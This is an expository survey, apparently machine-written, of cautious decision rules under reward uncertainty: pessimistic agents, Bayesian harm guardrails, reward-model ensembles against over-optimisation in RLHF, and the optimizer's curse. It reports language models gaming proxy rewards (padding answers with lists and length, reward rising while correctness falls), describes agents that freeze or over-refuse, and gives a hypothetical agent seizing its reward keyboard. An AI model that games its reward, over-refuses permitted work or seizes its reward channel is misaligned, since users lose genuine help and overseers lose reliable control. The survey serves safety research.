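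Discarding hypotheses by probability has its own weakness, because the result depends on how finely the hypotheses are divided. If H2 were split into 100 slightly different versions, each with a probability of 0.1%, every version would rank below H3. A planner that kept the most probable hypotheses up to a total of 85% would then keep H1 and H3 and lose the warning about the Shortcut. The split doesn't affect the percentile rule, which adds up the probability of all the versions that give an action the same value.

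### The pessimistic agent

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter designed an agent that discards improbable hypotheses once and has a fallback when the remaining ones forbid every action. Each hypothesis is a complete world-model that predicts observations and rewards from the history so far. The agent ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a set threshold, κ. It then finds the policy whose lowest expected reward under any of the kept models is highest. Cohen and Hutter call that lowest value the pessimistic value.

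In the three-action problem with the Road at −1,000 under H3, suppose the probabilities are 80% for H1, 12% for H2 and 8% for H3. At κ = 75% this procedure keeps only H1 and picks the Shortcut. At 90% it keeps H1 and H2 and picks the Road, and at 95% it keeps all three and picks Stay.

The agent also has a mentor, a person or policy known to be safe, who can choose an action on its behalf. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and computes how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. It defers to the mentor if this reward exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a pessimistic value of 0 means that every policy is as bad as possible under some kept model. In that case, the agent always defers to the mentor instead of freezing or picking an action at random.

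Cohen and Hutter prove three main results, assuming that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's hypotheses:

- In the long run, the agent's policy earns at least as much as the mentor's.
- The probability of deferring falls towards 0.
- For any event within a chosen limit of computational complexity, a high enough κ makes it as likely as the designer wishes that the agent never causes the event for the first time.

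The third result holds even if nobody can describe the event, and its proof relies on hypotheses that forbid actions. For any event E, such as a particular catastrophe, the agent's set includes a copy of the true model in which every reward after E is 0. The copy and the true model make the same predictions until E happens, so no evidence before then can make the copy less probable relative to the true model. As long as the agent keeps the copy, any policy that immediately causes E has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent then chooses another policy or, if none scores above 0, defers.

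Such copies exist for harmless events too, so the agent needs the mentor. When the mentor does something new and the rewards continue, this rules out the models that predicted zero reward, and the agent can then do the same thing. This works because the agent observes its rewards. A robot using inverse reward design doesn't, so it would have to treat the mentor's choices as demonstrations and infer from them which rewards are plausible.

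The agent does more than imitate its mentor. In one example, heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. Cohen and Hutter prove that, at any κ, the agent eventually picks heads more than half the time.

Cohen's informal example shows the benefit of a broad set of hypotheses. An agent on a computer in Oxford might consider both the hypothesis that its rewards depend on how satisfied its operators are and the hypothesis that they depend on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. Under the second hypothesis, the agent could get a high reward by seizing the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses wouldn't do this, because it expects that the seizure would dissatisfy its operators and so bring a low reward under the first.

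### The price of the guarantee

The probability that the agent ever breaks a precedent is at most

(1 − κ) / (prior probability of the copy in which E ends all reward)

Suppose this prior probability is one in a million and the designer wants 99% confidence. Then 1 − κ can be at most one in a hundred million, so the agent must plan for the worst case among models that cover 99.999999% of its belief. The bound may be loose, and κ could be lower if the mentor first acted alone for a while, because the true model would become more probable. More complicated events need an even higher κ, because their copies start with a lower probability.

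Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent could outperform people. They suggest that people very often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real, which such an agent could exploit. But 99% is far below the level of pessimism the bound requires in the example above, and fewer useful patterns are certain enough to exploit at that higher level. Cohen writes in his post that it is not clear to him "how useful the agent would be" at a level of pessimism that gave confidence in its safety. Shah commented on the post that the agent might end up always deferring to the mentor and so be of no use.

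The agent can also be run only with very simple sets of models. The theorem about deferring puts no bound on how long it takes for the requests to become rare, and Cohen expects a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it starts to act. He imagines approximating the agent in practice with an adversary that searches for a simple model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad.

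### Bounding the chance of harm

A planner can also use hypotheses to veto actions without ranking them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and rejects the action if the estimate is too high. The paper compares the guardrail to a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is correct. A majority vote could be wrong if the correct member is in the minority. The highest estimate from any member is at least as high as the correct member's, but it may come from a member who is much less credible than the others.

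Their method therefore ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps only the credible ones. A theory stays if its probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. With probabilities of 80%, 12% and 8%, setting α at 10% keeps the first two. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step,

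true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any kept theory

The data don't have to be independent samples, so the bound applies to an agent whose own actions affect what it sees.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a game with ten actions, whose average rewards depended on an unknown list of ten zeros and ones. The game "exploded" if a single reward exceeded a threshold, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. Each episode lasted up to 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail rejected every action. The guardrail rarely intervened when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. Intermediate values did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the probability of harm over the posterior.

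There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first, so a guarantee with 95% confidence requires α below about 1 in 20,000, which is small enough to paralyse the agent. In the experiment, the risk estimates were high enough more often than the theorem guarantees, which suggests that a larger α might be enough. But with a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, which are the most important ones to catch.

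The first open problem Bengio and colleagues list is how to limit overcaution. They warn that some simple theories may treat harmless actions as harmful and still fit the data, however much is collected. They suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's design.

A veto does help when an action loses only a little under the hypothesis that counts against it. In the original three-action table, the Road loses only 1 under H3. If "harm" means a loss of more than 10, the guardrail rejects the Shortcut and allows the Road, and a robot that picks the remaining action with the highest average reward takes the Road. If the Road is instead worth −1,000 under H3, the guardrail rejects it too, provided H3 is still among the hypotheses it checks.

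### Loss and catastrophe

To use a veto, someone has to decide how large a loss counts as harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale with two fixed points. The baseline value is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the expected value of a course of events unrelated to what she wants, such as a world in which every state is drawn at random. Performance V is catastrophic to degree d, between 0 and 1, if

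V ≤ d × orthogonal value + (1 − d) × baseline value

A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline. A catastrophe of degree 1 means losing as much as if everything people have built, and would have gone on to build, had disappeared. In a grid-world example, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from the good state people have already reached and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. The orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree one half.

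Marklund and colleagues reject the worst possible outcome as the lower point because it is what a malicious agent would bring about, whereas people usually fear an agent that does damage while pursuing something else. In their example, a Minecraft player has spent a long time building a city she loves. The worst city she can imagine is full of spider-shaped buildings, because she is so afraid of spiders. Replacing her city with random blocks would be a catastrophe, but it could look like a moderate setback on a scale whose lowest point is the spider city.

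The same researchers had used a different pair of values in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. The upper value was that of a policy with no information about the environment or the reward, such as a neural network with random weights, and the lower was that of optimising an unrelated reward. They later replaced the lower value because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve.

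Their definition is meant for judging a method of building agents, and it averages over the designer's uncertainty about the reward. A cautious planner could adapt it by computing both values separately under each hypothesis, with the baseline as zero and the drop from the baseline to the orthogonal value as one unit. This would supply the zero point and the scale that the posterior often leaves undetermined. If H3 assigns −1,000 to everything, including a world without the robot, no action falls below its baseline, so H3 no longer forbids any action.

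If H3 gives −1,000 to the Road alone and its orthogonal value is also −1,000, one trip along a familiar road is as bad under H3 as losing everything people have built. Most designers would find that implausible and could lower H3's probability before the robot plans. But the scale is meaningless under a hypothesis whose orthogonal value is above its baseline, such as one that rewards an empty world. Designers would also have to be careful about which hypotheses they dismissed, since a road across a failing dam might deserve a penalty of that size.

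## Reward-model ensembles in language-model training

Cautious planning fails when some hypothesis about the reward rules out every action, but language-model training mostly has the opposite problem, in which no hypothesis gives a harmful action a low reward. Researchers often use a few neural networks in place of a posterior over intended rewards, and these networks tend to make the same mistakes.

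### Learning a reward from preferences

It is hard to write a formula for the quality of an answer, so developers learn one from people's choices. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers then train a second neural network, the reward model, to give every response a score, r, that predicts these choices:

P(annotator prefers response 2 to response 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₂ − r₁)))

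If the scores are equal, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers response 2 is 50%. It rises to 73% if response 2 scores 1 point higher, and to 88% if it scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

Developers can use the finished reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers train the language model to write responses that score higher. They usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the original model, as measured by KL divergence.

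The reward model's score is a proxy reward. The reward model learned from a limited set of responses and overrates some of those outside it, so optimising the score can train the language model to produce these overrated responses. The score keeps rising, while the quality of the responses improves for a while and then often declines. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

### An ensemble in place of a posterior

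Researchers usually build an ensemble by training several reward models on the same preferences with different random seeds. The models fit the data about equally well, so they can serve as a small sample from a posterior. The usual aggregation rules then apply to their scores.

The evidence here consists of annotators' choices between responses, rather than a reward function written by a designer as in inverse reward design. Inverse reward design took so much computation because it required planning to work out what behaviour each possible proxy would have produced in a training environment. Comparisons between responses don't require this planning, because each has only two options and the annotator has seen both.

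With an ensemble, researchers lose control over what the reward hypotheses disagree about. In inverse reward design, a lava weight that never affected training keeps its prior uncertainty. In an ensemble, the spread comes from random seeds, and networks with different seeds may still extrapolate in the same way. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* lists calibration as a precondition for any of the cautious rules, meaning that the spread must reflect the models' actual uncertainty. Ordinary training makes calibration harder because it gives the same label to a response people prefer 51% of the time and one they prefer 99% of the time.

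The zero point is again a problem, because the annotators' choices don't determine it. Each reward model can have a different zero point for each prompt, which makes the lowest score in the ensemble meaningless. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

### The experiments of 2023

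Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge responses throughout training would have cost too much, so they borrowed a set-up from earlier work in which a much larger "gold" reward model replaces the human annotators. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label the preferred response in pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then trained ensembles of five smaller reward models, most with 44 million parameters, on those labels. In one version they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, because human annotators disagree about that often.

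"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" compares three ways of combining the scores from an ensemble: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for variance. With best-of-n sampling and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three ended with a better gold score than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to over-optimisation, while the other two rules did not.

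Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. The spread of scores helps to explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance within the ensemble grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the language model maximised the mean, but by only about 20% when it maximised mean minus variance. Without the variance penalty, training moved towards responses that only some of the reward models overrated.

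Randomly flipped labels are an easy kind of error for an ensemble to handle, because they don't consistently favour one type of response. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and reached a more negative conclusion. They also tested where an ensemble's diversity comes from. A reward model starts as a pretrained language model, and the reward models of Coste and colleagues all started from the same one. Eisenstein's team pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave them 25 reward models for every task and size.

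The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out preference data. At the largest model size, accuracy on a summarisation task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run were more likely to overrate the same responses.

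With best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by an ensemble of five reward models from different pretraining runs beat those of the original language model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for one reward model. The rule for combining the models' scores mattered less. The mean was usually best or close to it, the minimum was generally worse, and cautious rules had a slight advantage only with the smaller reward models on summarisation.

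Those win rates came from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the models under test. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as the judge, they found more over-optimisation after reinforcement learning. An evaluator trained on the same data can evidently miss the same faults.

Some faults persisted in every ensemble because all five reward models scored them as improvements. In a task about helpful conversation, reinforcement learning raised the share of answers written as lists to roughly 50%, though lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was instead for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

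Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for responses far from the training data. Optimisation pushes the language model towards those distant responses, where the reward models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### What five models are worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much protection is left when the models share some of their errors. Suppose J reward models each score a response with an error of variance v, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

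variance of the average error = v × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

effective number of models = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The effective number of models in an ensemble is how many models with independent errors would give an equally accurate average. If five models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average error is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 times that of a single model, so the effective number is 1/0.6, or about 1.7. With independent errors, the variance would be 0.2 times that of a single model.

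| Models | Variance if errors are independent | Variance at correlation 0.5 | Effective number at correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 1.90 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

At this correlation, no number of additional models is worth more than two independent ones.

A correlation of this size is realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models that labelled the same items, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

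The variance matters because optimisation selects for errors. If a language model writes n responses and the ensemble picks the one with the highest average score, the expected amount by which that score overstates the response's quality is at most

√(2 × variance of the average error × log n)

plus any constant offset for the prompt. This assumes that large errors are no more common than they would be with a Gaussian distribution. For five models at a correlation of 0.5 and n = 32, the bound is about 2.0 standard deviations of one model's error. A single model reaches the same bound at n = 8. So on this measure the ensemble allows the developer to search four times as many responses for the same risk, and a developer who searches harder than that has lost the benefit.

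### Errors that leave no disagreement

To see which errors the models' scores can reveal, Afrin and Shihab split each model's error into a part c that all the models share and a part u that is the model's own. If these parts are independent of each other,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the average squared distance between the models' scores and their mean. Averaging shrinks only the models' own errors, and disagreement measures only those. The shared part remains in the average at full size and doesn't appear in the disagreement at all.

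Low disagreement can therefore accompany a large error. Suppose that, for one type of response, five models have a shared error with a variance of 0.9 and individual errors with a variance of 0.1 each. The disagreement is 0.08, but the average of their scores has an error variance of 0.92. For another type, the models share no error and their individual errors each have a variance of 1. The disagreement is 0.8, ten times as large, but the error variance of the average is 0.2. A rule that penalises disagreement will penalise the second type more, even though the average is much more reliable for that type.

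No statistic computed from the scores can recover the error that the models share. Five models would all score a response 8 if its true quality were 8 and they shared no error, or if its true quality were 2 and they all overrated it by 6. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting it from the shared error leaves every score unchanged.

None of the main aggregation rules guards against an error that all the hypotheses share. If every hypothesis overrates an action by 6, the mean, the worst case, the soft minimum, mean minus variance, the percentile rule and the tail average all overrate it by 6 at every setting, because adding a constant to all the values adds the same constant to each of these scores. For the same reason, Rob would cross lava under any of these rules if the perception system labelled it as dirt.

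*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that a language model trained on the average score of an ensemble approaches the best possible one as the ensemble grows, if the reward models' errors average out to zero. If the reward models share a bias, training still converges, but to the language model that is best according to the biased average.

Combining models from different developers may not prevent a language model from earning more reward while its answers get worse. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems using the average verdict of four evaluators as its reward: itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The ensemble made the reward smoother. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

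Detecting shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human judgments or answers that a program can check. A single outside judge model is a poor substitute, because its own mistakes look like an error shared by the whole ensemble. If the judge's errors are independent of the ensemble's, they inflate the apparent shared variance by the variance of the judge's errors. Afrin and Shihab show that using two outside judges with independent errors solves this problem. Their method subtracts each judge's scores from the ensemble's and takes the covariance between the two sets of differences, which removes the judges' own errors. But good judges are hard to find. The two they tried had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where ensembles are most needed.

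They also compared six ways of combining five judges on mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and each rule picked one. On 120 test problems, the mean picked a correct solution 10.0% of the time, the best single judge 7.5%, and the minimum and a disagreement penalty 10.8% each. A perfect choice would have been right on about 37%. None of the differences from the mean was statistically clear. Using five judges instead of one improved accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average. This was one task with a very weak language model, so the rules may differ usefully elsewhere, but the result agrees with what Eisenstein and colleagues found three years earlier.

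### Pessimism without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the language model so that the responses people preferred become more likely than those they rejected. The change in a response's probability acts as an implied reward, which training can also over-optimise.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) apply the worst-case rule to this method. They divide the preference data into separate parts and train one version of the language model on each. The combined model gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any version gives it, after a correction for differences in scale.

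Suppose one version gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and another gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. If we ignore the correction, the lowest probabilities for the three answers are 10%, 30% and 20%, which become 17%, 50% and 33% when rescaled to add up to 100%. The second answer is now the most likely because both versions gave it 30%, though neither ranked it first. If the versions share no likely answer, drawing a response takes a long time, and Barla and colleagues suggest that the model could reply that it doesn't know.

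In tests, ordinary direct preference optimisation improved for a few passes through the data and then got much worse, while the ensemble improved and levelled off. At its best, the ensemble built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat the original model in 76.1% of comparisons, against 70.7% and 69.7% for two other methods designed to prevent over-optimisation. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Ensembles of two or three versions worked best, because each additional version left less data for the others.

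A proof shows that the method avoids over-optimisation, but it covers only a finite list of prompts and responses and requires many more versions than the experiments used. For 1,000 prompts, 1,000 responses and 95% confidence, the theorem's formula gives 84 versions. Training the versions on separate data makes only some of their errors independent. They all start from the same language model and learn from the same annotators, so they can share errors from either source.

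### Discounting rewards by disagreement

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's value by a number that grows with disagreement:

score = mean value / (1 + penalty × disagreement)

The disagreement measure combines the spread of five value estimates with the spread of ratings from three simulated annotators. Singha tested the method on grids and simulated walking robots, not on language models. The largest grid had a goal worth 10 and three traps that rewarded the agent for entering them, although the designer didn't want it to. In the last 100 episodes, the agent visited traps 274 times, 93.6% less than the roughly 4,290 visits under a standard learning method.

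The agent's average reward also fell, from about 166 to 1.23. Singha describes this as intentional, since most of the standard agent's reward came from the traps. But reaching the goal was worth 10, so an average of 1.23 suggests the cautious agent seldom reached it. An agent that avoided the traps and did nothing else would score nearly as well on the main measure.

Division, unlike subtraction, has the further defect of favoring disagreement when the mean value is negative, because a larger divisor brings the score closer to zero. Of two actions that both average −10, the rule ranks the one with more disagreement higher. Singha's proofs that the score behaves sensibly assume a value of at least zero, so the choice of zero point matters here too.

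The method's central assumption is that the reward can't be far wrong unless the value estimates or the annotators disagree. This assumption fails when they agree because they share the same error.

### Searching for a pessimistic reward model

Instead of hoping that random seeds will produce a reward model that exposes a fault, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, search for one. They start with an ordinary reward model and adjust it to make the following total as small as possible:

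(score of its own best-of-n choices − score of reference responses) + weight × error in predicting human preferences

The first part lowers the scores of the responses that the reward model currently scores highest. The last part keeps those scores from falling so far that the model no longer fits the annotators' choices. This amounts to a worst-case rule, with a built-in reference point, over all the reward models that fit the data reasonably well.

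They tested it by training a 1-billion-parameter language model to summarise posts. A larger language model compared its summaries with ones written by people, and the table shows how often the larger model preferred the trained model's.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to disastrous over-optimisation and the pessimistic one did not. Developers normally use the penalty, though, so the more relevant comparison for them is between 40.8% and 40.2%. On this task the pessimistic reward model replaced the KL penalty but hardly improved on it. It did better on a second task, writing positive film reviews, where the researchers knew the true reward. There it scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for the ordinary reward model with the penalty.

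An adversarial search could catch some of the errors that an ensemble's members share. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers in Eisenstein's data, so a reward model that gives no credit for lists should fit that data about as well as one that does. The search could find such a model even if training with five random seeds did not produce one. It can't help if annotators favour a fault, such as unnecessary length, because every reward model that fits their choices will then reward that fault. Xu and colleagues' proof also assumes that the true reward is among the models they search.

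### Measuring distance instead of disagreement

A response that looks very different from the training data deserves suspicion even if every reward model scores it highly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this idea to best-of-n sampling. A small network learns to predict the output of a fixed network built from the reward model's internal features. Its predictions are less accurate for unfamiliar responses, so the method treats prediction error as a measure of novelty and lowers a response's score more when the error is larger. This made selection more resistant to reward hacking as n grew. A version that didn't use the reward model's features showed little or no benefit.

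In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) also penalise responses for their distance from those written before reinforcement learning. They measure this distance in the internal representations of a reward model trained to discard information that doesn't help to predict preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that a separate language model had identified as reward hacking were extreme outliers, while normal responses stayed close to the earlier ones. Developers can therefore use the share of outliers to decide when to stop training.

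The choice of distance measure matters for these methods. In the summarisation test by Xu and colleagues, the language model that won 40.8% of comparisons had moved about ten times as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as the one that won 36.0%. A strict limit on that distance would have excluded the model with the higher win rate. Like the caution that kept Rob away from the pot of gold, any penalty on novelty can also discourage unusually good answers, which may be as unfamiliar as new ways of cheating.

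Estimates of uncertainty also need testing under optimisation, where the errors matter most. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares many ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty on fixed data. It leaves out language-model training so that differences in training don't obscure the quality of the estimates. But a method that does well on fixed data could still fail once a language model is trained against the reward model and starts producing responses that the reward model overrates.

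## Whether to be risk-averse at all: averaging against caution

The cautious rules all respond to the same complaint, that a robot which averages will drive onto lava if a weight of +10 is as likely as −10. Stuart Armstrong, formerly an AI safety researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thinks the fault lies in the weights. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, he argues that a designer who dislikes the plan an average produces should correct the reward hypotheses and keep averaging. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

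His argument has four steps:

1. Nothing guarantees that a rule like the minimum works, so anyone who uses it needs a reason to expect it to do better than the average.
2. Such a reason is a claim about what could go wrong and how bad that would be.
3. A designer who can state the claim can build it into the reward hypotheses, for instance by making a loss steeper or more probable.
4. Averaging over the improved hypotheses then guards against the same danger. It can also accept a small risk in return for a large enough gain, which the minimum can't do.

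Armstrong describes the argument as "not fully proven". In the lava example, it implies that Alice should not have treated very bad and very good outcomes as equally likely. If she thinks unfamiliar ground is sometimes terrible and at best slightly useful, she might give equal probability to weights of −10, 0 and +1. The average is then −3, and a robot that uses the average will take a detour around the unfamiliar ground.

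### Three kinds of variable

To compare the average with the minimum, Armstrong sorts the things that might matter into three kinds. Tradeable variables add value roughly in proportion, so more of one makes up for less of another. Necessary variables, such as the existence of conscious minds, make everything tradeable worthless if they fail. The remaining variables are disastrous if they go negative, and his example is suffering. The designer can list the candidates of each kind but doesn't know which of them really matter. Each hypothesis selects some candidates and scores the world as

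reward = (sum of tradeable variables) × (1 if every necessary variable is positive, otherwise 0) − Σ exp(−v)

where the last sum runs over the selected variables v that are disastrous if negative. The exponential is only 0.05 at v = 3, but it is 20 at v = −3 and about 22,000 at v = −10.

Suppose n of the N candidates of each kind matter, and every selection of n is equally likely. In the average reward, a tradeable variable gets n/N of its full weight, one failed necessary variable removes n/N of the tradeable total, and a disastrous variable gets n/N of its exponential penalty. Even if only one in 100 of the disastrous candidates is real, letting one fall to −10 lowers the average by 220. Maximizing the average therefore already leads to cautious plans, because the rewards themselves include the steep losses.

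The minimum handles disastrous variables much as the average does, apart from the factor n/N, but the two rules differ on necessary variables. If one of a trillion trillion candidates is necessary, the average allows the loss of one candidate in return for something worthwhile, while the minimum treats every candidate as necessary.

In Armstrong's most damaging case, the only truly necessary variable has already failed. Suppose there are ten candidates and the tradeable total is 1,000. The robot could attempt a repair that has a one-in-a-million chance of working and would reduce the total to 1.

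| | Leave things alone | Attempt the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the failed variable was necessary (10%) | 0 | 0.000001 |
| Value if it was not (90%) | 1,000 | 1 |
| Average | 900 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.000001 |

A robot that maximises the minimum attempts the repair no matter how much it gives up. It would do the same if the tradeable total were a billion.

This is a strong objection to the strict worst-case rule, but it mostly doesn't apply to milder rules. At τ = 10, the soft minimum is 23 for leaving things alone and 0.9 for the repair. The average over the worst 20% of cases is 500 for leaving things alone and 0.5 for the repair. This tail average gives the same wrong answer as the strict minimum only if q, the fraction of cases averaged, is 10% or less, because it then includes only the hypotheses that require the failed variable.

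Armstrong's method can also fail disastrously if a variable is left off the list or put in the wrong category. Misjudging n usually does little harm, because it only changes some weights by a constant factor. But an AI told to promote economic output and human survival has no reason to protect happiness, whatever formula combines the two. Taking the minimum doesn't protect happiness either if no hypothesis mentions it.

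### Unknowns that an opponent chooses

The lava's location doesn't depend on Rob's plan. A comment on *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* raises a different case, in which the unknowns are landmines placed by an opponent who wants the vehicle to hit one.

Suppose a robot must take one of two roads, and an opponent can mine one of them. The short road is worth 10 and the long road 8, but a mined road is worth −20. If the robot thinks the mine is equally likely to be on either road, the short road averages −5 and the long one −6, so it always takes the short road. An opponent who knows this will mine the short road, and the robot will get −20. If the robot instead chooses at random, taking the short road 48% of the time, it averages about −5.5 whichever road is mined. The worst-case rule gives this policy when the planner may randomise.

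Better probabilities don't fully replace the worst-case rule here. An averaging robot could work out that a clever opponent would mine the short road 52% of the time. At that probability both roads score −5.5, so the average gives the robot no reason to randomise, and if it always takes the same road, the opponent can exploit that. The reply therefore supports risk aversion while a robot faces opponents, such as people who may try to trick it, but it doesn't show that Rob should treat a natural lava field as an enemy.

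### The best-looking option is probably overrated

Even without an opponent, a robot that compares many plans tends to pick one it has overrated. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Their simplest example has three options, all worth 0. Each estimate has an independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so every estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Luke Muehlhauser notes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) that with 30 options, that average rises to about 2.

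Options usually differ in true value as well. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), about language models that repeatedly select changes to themselves by measured performance, gives a formula for this case:

average overstatement = (1 − signal share) × spread of the estimates × expected highest of n standard Gaussian draws

The signal share is the fraction of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences. The blog post *The best cause will disappoint you* (titotal, 2026) simulated a choice among 30 charities. Their true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives, and the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50. The signal share is therefore 100²/(100² + 50²) = 0.8, and the estimates have a standard deviation of about 112. The formula gives an overestimate of 0.2 × 112 × 2.04, or about 46 lives, compared with about 50 in the simulation.

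The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that an inflated estimate doesn't by itself mean a bad choice. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the option that looks best is still the best bet. Choices get worse when some estimates are much less certain than others. When titotal made the errors four times as large for half the charities, picking the highest estimate selected one of these speculative charities 93% of the time. About 70% of the choices between the best-looking charity of each type were wrong.

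Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. If the prior mean is 0, this amounts to multiplying the estimate by

1 / (1 + (error spread / true spread)²)

In the simulation, the factor was 0.8 for the well-evidenced charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones. With this correction, the choice between the two types was right 75% of the time.

The correction can make a robot avoid strange routes even if it is not risk-averse. Suppose the true values of Rob's possible routes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10.

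| Route | Estimate | Error spread | Factor | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 12 | 5 | 0.8 | 9.6 |
| Unfamiliar | 30 | 20 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Unfamiliar, looks terrible | −30 | 20 | 0.2 | −6 |

Rob takes the familiar route because its corrected average is higher. In the last row, the correction raises a very low uncertain estimate, whereas a risk-averse rule such as mean minus variance would lower it further. A correct posterior mean already includes the correction, so the optimiser's curse is a reason to improve the probabilities, but not to be risk-averse once they are right.

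The same reasoning applies to a result in *From Curiosity to Caution*, which proves that correctly adjusted pessimism achieves a strictly higher average true reward than plain best-of-n selection in a Gaussian model. No rule can achieve a higher average than selecting by a correct posterior mean computed from the same information, so the pessimism must be making up for a correction that the original scores lacked.

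The bias gets worse if the robot acts only when a plan looks better than doing nothing. For example, if a route is really worth −5 and the robot's estimate of it has a standard deviation of 5, the robot correctly stays at home 84% of the time. In the remaining 16%, it overrates the route by 7.6 on average, according to the calculation in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, so it expects to gain 2.6 but loses 5.

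The correction is easy in a simulation because the programmer knows both spreads. titotal notes that in practice people see only estimates that mix real differences with errors. Errors shared by several options weaken the curse, so a correction that treats them as independent is too large. For reasons like these, GiveWell, which ranks charities, makes no explicit correction, though it discounts some weak evidence heavily. Rob has even less information, since he never observes the intended reward and so can't compare his estimates with it.

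### Trade-offs that nobody can write down

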